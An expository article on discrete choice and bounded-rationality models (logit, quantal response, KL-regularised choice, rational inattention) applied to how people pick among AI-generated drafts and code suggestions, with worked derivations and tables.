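# Modelling how people choose among AI-generated options: discrete choice and bounded rationality

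## The choice problem and the basic models

Discrete choice models describe how people pick one option from a finite list. Psychologists first used them to explain how people judge which of two lights is brighter. Economists later used them to predict who would drive to work and who would take the train. Researchers now use them to model how people choose among AI outputs.

Suppose a person asks a language model for a cover letter and gets three drafts, A, B and C. The person reads them, carefully or not, and keeps one. The *menu* is the set of options a person sees at one moment, here the three drafts. The *utility* of a draft is a number for how much the person values it. Nobody can observe utility directly, so analysts infer it from choices. A choice model must assign each draft a *choice probability*, the share of times the person would keep it if the same menu came up many times.

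Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, state that the options in a discrete choice model must cover every possibility, exclude one another and be finite in number. These conditions take more care to meet with AI drafts of a letter than with a bus and a train, because the person can often ask for three more drafts, combine A's opening with B's ending, or give up and write the letter alone. The modeller must either include "none of these" as an option or limit the model to occasions when the person kept a draft. The same approach works when an assistant shows a single suggestion, because the person still has two options, accepting the suggestion or going without it.

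Models of choice need probabilities because people don't always keep the draft with the highest utility. They run out of time, skim, misjudge and change their minds. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that theories of choice should start from such limits. Choosing under limits of attention, time, information or computation is called *bounded rationality*. Simon proposed that people search until they find something good enough and then stop. For example, someone who would settle for any draft worth 0.4 or more, and who first reads one worth 0.5, keeps it and never opens the better one. The models below are cruder because they have no reading order or stopping rule, and they represent every limit on the chooser with one quantity, the amount of noise.

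### Random utility

In a *random utility model* each option's total utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total:

total utility of A = u(A) + ε(A)

and likewise for B and C. Everything then depends on the distribution of the noise terms ε.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that the noise terms follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the experiments behind this line of work, in which subjects compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. Their choices followed the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. Normal noise reproduces that pattern. The chance of picking A over B is Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference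 between the two noise terms. Economists call this the probit model. It is harder to use with more than two options because the probabilities then have no simple formula.

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, also a psychologist, placed the restriction on the choice probabilities themselves. Luce's axiom is that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Suppose every option has some chance of being chosen. Let v(A) be the probability of A divided by the probability of draft C on the full menu, with v(B) and v(C) defined in the same way. By the axiom, the odds of A against B equal the ratio of v(A) to v(B) on every menu that contains both. Since the probabilities on any menu must add up to one, the probability of A is v(A) divided by the sum of the v's on that menu.

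What the axiom leaves open is how v relates to utility. The simplest idea is to let v be the utility, but Goeree and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Negative utilities would give negative probabilities, and adding a constant to every utility would change the predictions. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, for instance, the simple ratio gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Add 1 to each utility, which should be harmless, and they become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Exponentials remove both problems. With v(A) = exp(λ × u(A)), the result is the *logit rule*:

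P(A) = exp(λu(A)) / (exp(λu(A)) + exp(λu(B)) + exp(λu(C)))

This choice rule is called softmax in machine learning, and is also known as the Luce or Boltzmann rule. The *precision* λ sets how strongly choice depends on utility. When λ is zero, the person is equally likely to keep any of the drafts, and as λ goes to infinity, the probability that they keep the best one approaches one.

The economist Daniel McFadden joined the two approaches in the 1970s by showing that the logit rule is also a random utility model with a particular kind of noise. He wanted a practical tool, and an early use was forecasting demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened. He received a share of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for this work. James Heckman, who shared that prize, derives the rule from both random utility and Luce's axiom in lecture slides (Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice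 Models*).

### From Gumbel noise to the logit rule

The noise that produces the logit rule follows the Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail. Each draft's noise term is drawn independently, and the chance that it falls below x is exp(−exp(−λx)).

If draft A's total utility is t, A is chosen when the totals for B and C are both below t. B's total is below t when its noise is below t − u(B), which has probability exp(−exp(−λ(t − u(B)))). The expression for C has the same form. Because the noise draws are independent, the probability that A is chosen, given t, is the product of the two.

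Next, weight this by how likely A's total was to come out at t in the first place. That density is

λ exp(−λ(t − u(A))) × exp(−exp(−λ(t − u(A))))

Now multiply the pieces together. Each inner term splits into a part with t and a part with a utility, since exp(−λ(t − u)) = exp(−λt) × exp(λu). The three double exponentials therefore merge into one. Writing S for the sum exp(λu(A)) + exp(λu(B)) + exp(λu(C)), the product is

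exp(λu(A)) × λ exp(−λt) × exp(−S exp(−λt))

The last step is to integrate over all possible values of t. Substituting s = exp(−λt) turns the integral into exp(λu(A)) times the integral of exp(−S × s) for s from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. The result is exp(λu(A)) / S, the logit rule. The same argument works for any number of drafts.

In the derivation, λ also determines the amount of noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a guide for travel forecasters, gives the variance of Gumbel noise as π²/(6λ²), so higher precision means less noise. The standard deviation is about 1.28 at λ = 1 and about 0.32 at λ = 4.

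With two options the logit rule reduces to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(A) − u(B))))

Only the difference in utility matters. If A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's and λ is 1, people choose A 62% of the time. Thurstone's normal noise with the same variance gives 61%, so fit is rarely a reason to prefer one model over the other when menus have two options. The same formula applies to accepting or rejecting a suggestion, with the utility of rejecting fixed at zero. If accepting has a utility of 1 and λ is still 1, people accept 73% of the time.

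Koyejo calls these models the workhorse of machine learning from human preferences. When developers fit a score to comparisons between two model responses, that score, which they call "reward", is the utility in a choice model. The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to full rankings by treating a ranking as a sequence of logit choices, each from the remaining options. The probability that someone ranks three drafts in the order A, B, C is the probability of choosing A from all three multiplied by the probability of choosing B from the remaining two.

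### Three drafts, worked through

Suppose the three drafts A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding the same constant to all three would not change the choice probabilities, so C's zero does not mean that it is worthless. At λ = 1 the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 5.37. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the choice probabilities.

| Draft | Utility | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
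|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

(The columns don't add up to exactly one because of rounding.) At λ = 1, the person keeps a draft other than the best one about half the time. At λ = 4, this happens about one time in eight, and the person nearly always keeps B instead. The λ = 0 column assumes that a person who makes no effort to compare the drafts picks uniformly at random. Such a person might well favor the first draft on the screen, and models with a default distribution allow for that.

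These numbers illustrate Luce's axiom. At λ = 1 the odds of A over B are 0.51 to 0.31, or about 1.65. If C is removed from the menu, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the odds are still about 1.65. This property, called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), means that the ratio of any two options' choice probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both. Under the logit rule the ratio is exp(λ(u(A) − u(B))), which doesn't depend on any other option.

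IIA has an odd consequence when options resemble each other. Suppose the system adds a fourth draft that is A with a few words changed, also worth 1. At λ = 1 the logit rule gives A and its near-copy 0.34 each, B 0.20 and C 0.12. B's share falls by a third even though the added draft offers nothing new. Someone who chose B for its warmer tone has no obvious reason to switch because there is now a second formal draft, and choices in experiments with similar options often violate IIA. The problem comes from the derivation's assumption that noise is independent across options, since whatever makes a person like A a bit more than expected will also make them like its near-copy more.

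### Quantal response, for one person and for several

Game theorists reached the same rule in a different way and call it *quantal response*. Standard game theory assumes a best response, meaning that the player always takes the option with the highest expected payoff. A quantal response function turns expected payoffs into probabilities, so that better options are more likely but not certain. Goeree and colleagues describe this as replacing best responses with better responses. Errors that lose more utility are less common. Among the three drafts, picking B loses 0.5 in utility and picking C loses 1, so the person picks C less often. The logit rule is the usual quantal response function, though others exist.

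When one person chooses among three drafts, the formula gives the choice probabilities directly from the utilities. In a game with several players, each player's payoffs also depend on what the others do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define an equilibrium for such games in which every player responds noisily and has beliefs about the others that match how they behave.

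In an example from Goeree and colleagues, two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 gets congested, so it pays V − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there. With the Luce ratio as the response function, the probability of choosing location 1 is (V − p) / (V − p + 0.5). In equilibrium this probability must equal p, because any other belief would lead to behaviour that contradicts it. The solution is p = 0.5 when V = 1 and p = 2/3 when V = 5/3. The person with the cover letters faces no such condition, because the value of draft A to them does not depend on anyone's guess about which draft they will keep.

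The equilibrium version can also magnify noise. In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. Standard theory predicts, by backward reasoning from the last turn, that the first player will take at once. In the experiments that Goeree and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% did. If the second player sometimes passes when they "should" take, passing in the first round can earn the first player more than taking, so one player's small errors change the other's best choice. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that as the noise goes to zero in the logit version, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's. They also fitted the model to data from several experiments.

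Researchers disagree about how much a good fit proves. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that without further restrictions on the noise, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any normal form game (one in which players move once, at the same time). Goeree and colleagues explain how, using two options that pay 1 and 2. The better option has no noise. The worse one gets a bonus of 2 with some high probability and a large penalty otherwise, sized so that the noise averages zero. If the bonus comes 90% of the time, people choose the worse option 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applied work assumes independent and identically distributed noise, which rules out such constructions because equal payoffs must then give equal probabilities, and the better of two options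 can never be the less likely choice.

That answer seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to individual choice as much as to games. But it relies on the noise assumption, which near-duplicate drafts call into question. The logit rule is also harder to test on AI drafts than in games played for money, where the experimenter knows the payoffs. The utilities of drafts are usually unknown, and an analyst who is free to choose them can make the rule exactly match any three positive shares from a single menu, such as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. A perfect fit is then no evidence for the rule. To test it, an analyst needs either a second menu, to check whether the odds between drafts stay the same, or a measure of the drafts' quality that does not come from the same choices.

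### Precision and the scale of utility

The logit rule depends on precision and utility only through their product, so multiplying every utility by four and dividing λ by four leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The shares 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 could come from someone with λ = 4 and utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, or from someone with λ = 1 and utilities of 4, 2 and 0. The first person compares the letters more precisely, while the second cares four times as much about which one is sent. We therefore can't tell from one dataset whether someone is more rational or cares more about the outcome.

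The scale of a logit model cannot be estimated from the data, so analysts usually set it to 1 and estimate everything else relative to it. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that the scale still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a particular context. Suppose a company fits a logit model to paid raters who have ten minutes per comparison, then uses it to predict what hurried office workers will pick. Even if the two groups value the drafts identically, the fitted utilities reflect the raters' more consistent choices, so the model will overstate how often the office workers pick the draft they value more.

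Separating precision (λ) from the scale of utility requires information beyond the choices themselves. Laboratory experiments often pay subjects in money, and if one dollar counts as one unit of utility, λ has a definite size. This still relies on an assumption about utility, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Comparing two conditions often works better. If the same people judge the same drafts with and without a time limit, and the fitted utilities shrink by half under the limit, then precision has halved, provided that the time limit did not also change what people want from a letter.

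### What the randomness stands for

Goeree and colleagues attribute the noise either to bounded rationality or to variables the analyst has not observed, and note that economists more often take the second view. The unobserved variables can be features of the occasion or of the person. The shares 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 therefore have at least three possible explanations, which lead to quite different advice for whoever designs the menu.

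If the noise is error, then 1, 0.5 and 0 are the full values of the drafts, and a person who keeps B has misjudged. Choosing from the menu at λ = 1 gives them an average value of 0.66. An assistant that showed only draft A would raise that to 1, so the menu leaves them worse off than seeing A alone.

Suppose instead that the noise stands for tastes that the analyst cannot see. The person might keep B because they know that this employer dislikes formality, or because they want a different tone from last week. The noise is then part of each draft's value, and every choice is correct. With the noise centred on zero, the draft that the person keeps is worth 1.68 on average (the natural logarithm of 5.37, the sum of the exponentials), while draft A alone would be worth 1. An assistant that showed only A would therefore reduce the average value by 0.68, which is more than it added under the earlier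 interpretation.

Another possibility is that each user's preference is fixed, but users differ from one another. This is close to how McFadden recalled the original idea in ACCESS Magazine, a transport research magazine. In his account, tastes vary across a population, the attributes of the options set a tipping point in that distribution, and the people on either side of it choose differently. Here, about half the users always want A, three in ten always want B and the rest always want C. Showing everyone A would give about half of them a draft they didn't want, but an assistant that had learned each user's favourite could show only that draft and leave nobody worse off. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications pool the data across individuals, which hides differences of this kind.

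Data with one choice per person cannot separate these explanations, but repeated choices help. Suppose the same people see the same menu again after they have forgotten it. If they differ only in stable tastes, they will all make the same choice as before. If fresh noise enters each time, only about 39% will. Even repeated choices cannot distinguish errors from shifting tastes, because both make a person inconsistent from one day to the next. For some AI outputs, an outside standard can distinguish them. A candidate label for a photograph is right or wrong, so someone who picks the wrong one has made a mistake whatever their tastes. A cover letter has no such standard, so any conclusion about whether the user is better off with one draft or three depends on an assumption that the choices alone cannot test.

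## KL-regularised choice and the pull of the default

A person who doesn't compare three drafts may still favour one of them, such as the draft at the top of the screen or the one most like their last letter. The *default distribution*, written q, gives the probability that a person would choose each option without evaluating any of them. Suppose draft C appears first, and someone who doesn't read the drafts chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Models of *KL-regularised choice* describe how far evaluation moves the person's choice probabilities away from q.

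### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probabilities with which the person actually chooses. The KL divergence measures how far p lies from q:

KL(p‖q) = p(A) ln(p(A)/q(A)) + p(B) ln(p(B)/q(B)) + p(C) ln(p(C)/q(C))

It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The model assumes that the person chooses p to maximise

expected utility − (1/λ) × KL(p‖q)

The second term is the cost of departing from the default. Higher precision λ makes departures cheaper.

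To find the best p, consider moving a tiny amount of probability, δ, from B to A. Expected utility rises by δ × (u(A) − u(B)), and the cost rises by (δ/λ) × (ln(p(A)/q(A)) − ln(p(B)/q(B))). At the maximum no such move pays, so the two changes must be equal, and the same goes for every other pair of drafts. This means that λu − ln(p/q) is the same number for all three drafts, so p is proportional to q × exp(λu):

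P(A) = q(A) exp(λu(A)) / (q(A) exp(λu(A)) + q(B) exp(λu(B)) + q(C) exp(λu(C)))

The maximum is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex in p. If q is uniform, it cancels and leaves the logit rule. The formula also implies that a person never picks a draft whose default probability is zero, however good the draft is, so applications usually give every option a positive default probability.

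With the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 from before, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Draft | Utility | Default (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

At λ = 1 the worst draft, C, is the most likely choice. A overtakes it once λ passes ln 3 ≈ 1.1, because C's default probability is three times A's. The person has no better plan at λ = 1 than the probabilities in the table, which have an expected utility of 0.48 and a KL penalty of 0.09, leaving 0.39. Sticking to the default has an expected utility of 0.30 and no penalty. Always keeping A has an expected utility of 1 but a penalty of 1.61, leaving −0.61.

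Developers use the same formula when they train language models on human feedback, with q as the original model's distribution over answers. The formula also describes which outputs a person picks from a menu sampled from a generator, with q as the generator's distribution. Here, q describes a person's habits instead.

### Where the cost might come from

The derivation takes the KL cost as given. Theorists have justified it in several ways, which differ on what the person finds hard.

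Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, model a decision maker who must make an effort to bring about the outcome they want. This effort reduces utility, and when the reduction takes a particular form, which the paper characterises with axioms, choices follow the logit rule. Because the difficulty lies in carrying out the decision, the model fits someone who wants draft A but clicks on B by accident better than it fits someone who never read A.

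In the working-paper version, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) point out that their approach, unlike random utility, adjusts the utility a person achieves for the number of options. This matters when deciding how many drafts to show. If three drafts are each worth 1 and λ = 1, the menu is worth 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10, in the random utility model, because every extra draft brings another draw of noise that might be favourable. In the KL model with a uniform default, the menu is worth exactly 1. The two models predict the same choices, but more drafts of equal quality make the person better off only in the random utility model.

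*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) models the effort of working out what to do. It treats information processing as a change of state in a thermodynamic system, and the decision maker trades expected utility against relative entropy, also called KL divergence. The analogy gives a precise measure of this effort, but it cannot establish that the measure holds for human thinking.

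### Rational inattention

Matějka and McKay give the most developed account in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). They assume that the person starts with beliefs about the options, doesn't know what they are worth, and has to decide what to find out. The person can investigate in any way, such as reading one draft closely and ignoring the rest, or checking only for factual errors. Investigating lowers the person's payoff in proportion to how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the person is sure. They motivate this with someone who asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers the payoff by the same amount.

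They prove that the best strategy leads to the KL rule, where 1/λ is the price of information. The person now works out the default q, which is the probability of choosing each option, averaged over all the values the options might have. It depends on the person's beliefs and on the price of information. When the person cannot tell the options apart in advance, q is uniform and the ordinary logit rule follows.

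An example with a coding assistant shows how beliefs set the default. Suppose accepting a good suggestion is worth 1, accepting a bad one is worth −1, and rejecting is worth 0. The person believes that a share g of suggestions are good. By the theorem, with λ = 1, the default probability q of accepting is the value that maximises

g × ln(1 − q + q × e) + (1 − g) × ln(1 − q + q/e)

Solving this for different beliefs gives the following.

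| Believed share of good suggestions | Default probability of accepting | Accepts a good one | Accepts a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 74% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bad suggestion is equally bad in every row, and checking it takes the same effort. A person who trusts the assistant more checks less, and once their trust reaches about 73%, they accept every suggestion without reading it. That is their best strategy given the effort checking takes, even though more than a quarter of what they accept may be bad.

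Rational inattention also addresses the near-copy problem. Matějka and McKay show that a person who knows, before evaluating two options, that they are equally good will treat them as one option. Adding a copy of draft A would then split A's share in two and leave the shares of B and C unchanged. But two long drafts may look different until someone reads both, so the person may not know beforehand that they are equivalent.

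The result relies on the entropy-based cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs, rational inattention can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise, for a given set of prior beliefs. So if a logit curve fits data from people who share one set of beliefs, we can't conclude that they are allocating attention optimally, because noisy utilities would explain the same curve.

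### Axioms, and other costs

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the logit rule from axioms about how an agent should choose. One axiom requires the odds between two options to depend only on the difference in their utilities. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. This argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference, including Thurstone's normal curve, satisfies the axioms, so they don't establish the logit formula for accepting or rejecting a single suggestion.

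Another axiom requires an option's probability to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that option. Together with the other axioms, this implies that the menu's value equals expected utility plus a bonus of 1/λ times the entropy of the choice. At λ = 1, removing A from the three drafts lowers the menu's value from 1.68 to 0.97, a loss of 0.71. The formula 1 − exp(−0.71) gives A's choice probability, 0.51. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose.

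Pitis uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce aimed to model human choice, so the theorem isn't a finding about people. Pitis also warns against using the rule when a menu contains near-copies. His theorem covers the uniform default. For the KL version, he notes that the odds also include the ratio of the two options' default probabilities.

Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, replaces the KL cost with a wider family of divergences, including the Pearson divergence, which adds up squared departures from the default. For a fixed default, the Pearson cost makes p equal to q × (1 + (λ/2) × (u − m)), where m is the average utility under the default, as long as no probability falls below zero. In the draft example with λ = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.22 and 0.51, so the default has more pull than under KL. Values of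 λ aren't directly comparable across costs, but the way probabilities change with λ also differs. C's probability reaches zero when λ is about 6.7 under the Pearson cost, but it never reaches zero under KL.

Ortega shows how to recover the cost from behaviour by scaling all the losses up or down, changing individual losses slightly, and observing how the choices change. He demonstrates this on toy problems with simulated decision makers. In principle, an experimenter could do the same with people by changing the stakes of a choice between drafts.

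In *Information Geometry of Bounded Rationality*, which is also purely theoretical, Karlström and Persson (2026) depart further from the standard model by placing entropy-based choice and "quantum-like" models in one geometric framework. Quantum-like models use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe choices that depend on context or on the order of questions. They don't imply that brains are quantum computers. For example, a person might judge draft B differently after reading draft A. The KL rule can represent this only by letting q or u change with the reading order.

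### Separating liking from habit

In the KL rule, a default probability of q has the same effect as adding ln(q)/λ to the option's utility, because q × exp(λu) equals exp(λ × (u + ln(q)/λ)). Draft C is three times as likely as draft A under the default, which is equivalent to a utility advantage of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at λ = 1, but only (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.27 at λ = 4.

Two people with λ = 1 can have different defaults and values but the same choice probabilities. Suppose one has default probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for drafts A, B and C, and values them at 1, 0.5 and 0. The other has a uniform default and values them at 1, 0.5 and 1.10. Both choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.37, 0.22 and 0.41, so data from this menu alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters to a designer because the first person favours C out of habit and would be better off if A came first, while the second thinks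 C is the best draft and would be worse off if the assistant stopped offering it.

Changing the conditions can separate them. The table shows what happens if A takes C's place at the top of the screen, and what happens if the letter becomes four times as important. It assumes that position alone produces the default.

| Condition | Habit: A, B, C | Liking: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original menu | 0.37, 0.22, 0.41 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.41 |
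| A moved to the top | 0.75, 0.15, 0.09 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.41 |
| Stakes four times higher | 0.84, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.57 |

Moving the drafts is the cleaner test if the default depends on position. If the habit is to pick the shortest draft, reordering won't change which one people pick, and the analyst will mistake habit for preference. An experimenter would then have to change the draft's length without changing its value, which is harder.

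The prediction that raising the stakes makes the two people diverge sharply assumes a fixed default, but under rational inattention the default changes with the stakes. The person who believes that 70% of code suggestions are good accepts 84% of the bad ones. If the stakes double and the default stays at 0.93, they will accept 65% of the bad ones. If they also rethink how much to check, as Matějka and McKay assume, the default drops to 0.76 and they accept only 30%. An analyst who treats the default as fixed would probably interpret the larger drop as a jump in precision.

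Changing the menu can help too, but removing a draft is not enough. If B disappears and the remaining default probabilities keep their ratio, the odds between A and C stay the same for both people. Showing different drafts in the same slots on the screen is more useful. Matějka and McKay give two conditions for such data. First, the odds between two slots must not change when only the draft in a third slot changes. Second, when two slots hold the same draft, the odds between them must be the same whichever draft it is. Nobody can like one copy of a draft more than another, so those odds equal the ratio of the slots' default weights. With at least three slots that people sometimes choose, the choices fit the KL rule with fixed weights if and only if both conditions hold. An analyst can check both without knowing the utilities.

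### What quantal response rules out

Quantal response models in general have similar problems. Haile and colleagues found that these models can fit any behaviour if the noise is unrestricted. This holds even if we make one of two seemingly strict assumptions, that the noise terms are independent across options or that they all have the same distribution. The proof also covers one person choosing alone, so with only one of these assumptions, we could learn nothing about that person's utilities from their choices on a single menu.

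The way researchers fit λ adds to the concern. Haile and colleagues note that papers on games usually estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment, and that some studies that tried to hold the noise fixed across versions found a poor fit. If λ has to be re-estimated for every menu, the model can summarise choices but can't predict choices from a new menu.

An analyst can test a random utility model by holding the noise fixed while changing either the utilities or the menu. If only the utilities change, the combined share of the options whose utilities rose most must not fall. If only the menu changes, removing an option must not lower another option's share, and there are further limits on how fast shares can rise. For example, suppose people choose draft A over B 90% of the time and over C 90% of the time. B beats A in at most 10% of cases, and so does C, so people must choose A at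 least 80% of the time when all three are on the menu. This bound holds for any random utility model with fixed noise, whatever the shape of the noise.

Rational inattention can break these rules, so changing the menu can distinguish it from random utility. Matějka and McKay describe someone choosing between a safe option and one that pays only in an unlikely situation. With only those two, the person takes the safe option without investigating. Adding a third option, with a large gain in the likely situation and a large loss in the unlikely one, makes it worth finding out which situation holds. When the unlikely one does, the person sometimes picks the option they previously ignored. The new option has made an existing one more popular, which cannot happen in any random utility model.

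In reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed restricting the response function directly, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an option's payoff makes it more likely, and options with higher payoffs are more likely. They apply these conditions to a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice, the other wants to avoid a match, and one of the matches pays 9 instead of 1. The conditions allow only 16.7% of possible combinations of choice probabilities. They also imply that a player will choose an action more often when its payoff rises, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change in this game. Goeree and colleagues report that laboratory results support their prediction.

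Restricted quantal response is testable, at least where the experimenter sets the payoffs. But its requirement that people be more likely to choose better options may not hold for AI drafts. Goeree and colleagues show that if one option's noise is much larger than the others', people may choose it often even when it is the worst, and almost never choose a better option with little noise. This could happen with a draft in an unusual style that some readers love and most dislike.

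They also question whether noise stays the same when stakes rise. In their example, a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments in which choices did not become less noisy as payoffs grew, and a rule based on payoff ratios fitted better than the logit rule. If people choose among drafts in that way, the stakes test for habit and liking would fail, because their errors would grow in proportion to the stakes.

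### Proposals that are hard to check

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, apply the KL rule to an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, one at a time. The user accepts each proposal or rejects it and keeps the current version. With only two responses, the KL rule says that the log-odds of accepting are λ times the gain in utility plus ln(q(accept)/q(reject)). Zhu and colleagues assume that the default leans further towards rejection the more a proposal differs from the current version. A small patch is easy to inspect, and a rewrite of the whole program isn't. Their formula is

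P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (gain − ρ × g(d))))

where d is the distance between the proposal and the current version, g is an increasing function that is zero at zero distance, and ρ sets how heavily distance counts. Suppose a proposal would improve the work by 2, with λ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d². The user accepts it 82% of the time at distance 1, 50% at distance 2 and 8% at distance 3.

The distance penalty is a modelling choice, which Zhu and colleagues support with older research on people's preference for the status quo and on mental load. They acknowledge that the right measure of distance depends on the task. In code, a one-line change that affects many files may be harder to check than a long change to one function. As before, the model can't separate liking from habit. A user may reject a rewrite because they find it too hard to check or because they dislike having their program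 rearranged, and the formula fits both explanations.

An assistant has to trade off learning ρ against making proposals that the user will accept. Zhu and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the most informative proposal is always one that the user will probably reject. They measure how informative a proposal is by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in ρ would noticeably shift the user's response. For this model it equals λ² × g(d)² × P(accept) × P(reject). The product of the two probabilities is largest when acceptance and rejection are equally likely, but g(d)² is still growing at that point because ρ matters more for distant proposals. The Fisher information therefore peaks at a greater distance, where the user is more likely to reject than accept.

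In the example, the gain equals the distance, and λ, ρ and g are the same as above. Acceptance and rejection are equally likely at distance 2, where the information is 4. The information peaks at about 12 near distance 3, where the user accepts only about 17% of the time. An assistant that always made the proposal the user was most likely to accept would learn very little about what this user can evaluate.

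Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that a rejection can be useful evidence, but an expected rejection provides little information. A proposal is most informative on average when it is likely to be rejected. By the same formula, about five-sixths of the expected information at that peak comes from the occasional acceptance. Rejections are most informative when they are surprising, as when a user turns down a small and clearly useful change.

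To test whether this matters for planning, they built an assistant that looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible response would change its beliefs about the user. They tested it on simulated users in two tasks, with 200 runs per condition. In one task, a short shared path splits into four branches, and the assistant has five proposals to get the user to the end of the branch they secretly prefer. When distance counted heavily (ρ = 0.30), it succeeded in 51.5% of runs. An assistant that also learned about the individual user but planned only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and one that ignored the difficulty of checking never succeeded.

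This is because jumping from the start to the right end point gains 9.5 but covers six steps, so with squared distance the penalty is 0.30 × 36 = 10.8. Even the perfect proposal is more likely to fail than to succeed, so the assistant has to approach in smaller moves. At ρ = 0.18 the penalty is only 6.5, and the two-step planner did no better than simpler planners. Its advantage also shrank when the shared path was worth more.

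The other task isolates the value of learning. The assistant can make two proposals and must find out which of two goals the user prefers. It can propose a goal immediately, or first propose a smaller step towards one of the goals to see how the user responds. The two-step planner always started with the smaller step and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. The one-step planner always proposed a goal immediately and succeeded in 55.0%. An assistant that looked two steps ahead but didn't anticipate learning from the first response succeeded in only 55.5%, so the gain came from planning to learn. The two-step planner's average utility was only modestly higher than the one-step planner's, at 4.73 against 4.53, because the wrong goal was still worth 4 and the right one 5.

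Both tasks used only simulated users, who accepted and rejected according to the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them. The assistant only had to work out their individual parameters. The tasks did not test whether people respond to distance in this way, so the success rates show only what an assistant could gain if they do.

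## Which outputs get selected when a model supplies the menu

A choice rule gives the probability that a person keeps each draft on a particular menu. But a developer who collects the drafts thousands of people kept wants to know what those drafts look like as a group. That depends on the generator as well as the people, because nobody can keep a draft the generator never offered.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this with image generators in mind that show four pictures per prompt. In their *K-choice model*, a generator with distribution p produces K outputs independently, and a person picks one by the logit rule. Call w(x) = exp(λu(x)) the *choice weight* of output x. (Ferbach and colleagues set λ to 1.)

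To find the selected share of x, start with a single slot on the menu. The chance that x fills it is p(x). If it does, the person picks it with probability w(x) divided by the total weight on the menu, averaged over whatever the other K − 1 slots might hold. All K slots are alike, so the total is K times as large:

selected share of x = p(x) × H(x)

H(x) = K × average of [w(x) / (w(x) + total weight of the K − 1 rivals)]

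H is the *selection factor*. The fraction in brackets is a probability, so it can't be more than 1 and H can't be more than K. For example, a menu of four can at most quadruple an output's share, however much people like the output.

### Bigger menus and better choosers

Suppose half of a generator's letters are good, and a good letter has three times the choice weight of a bad one. At λ = 1, the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. With two letters per menu (K = 2), a quarter of menus contain two good letters, half contain one of each, and a quarter contain two bad ones. The person picks the good letter from a mixed menu three times in four, so the share of selected letters that are good is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The table compares this share with that of a perfect chooser, who picks a good letter whenever the menu contains one.

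| Menu size K | Logit choice | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Very large | 0.750 | 1.000 |

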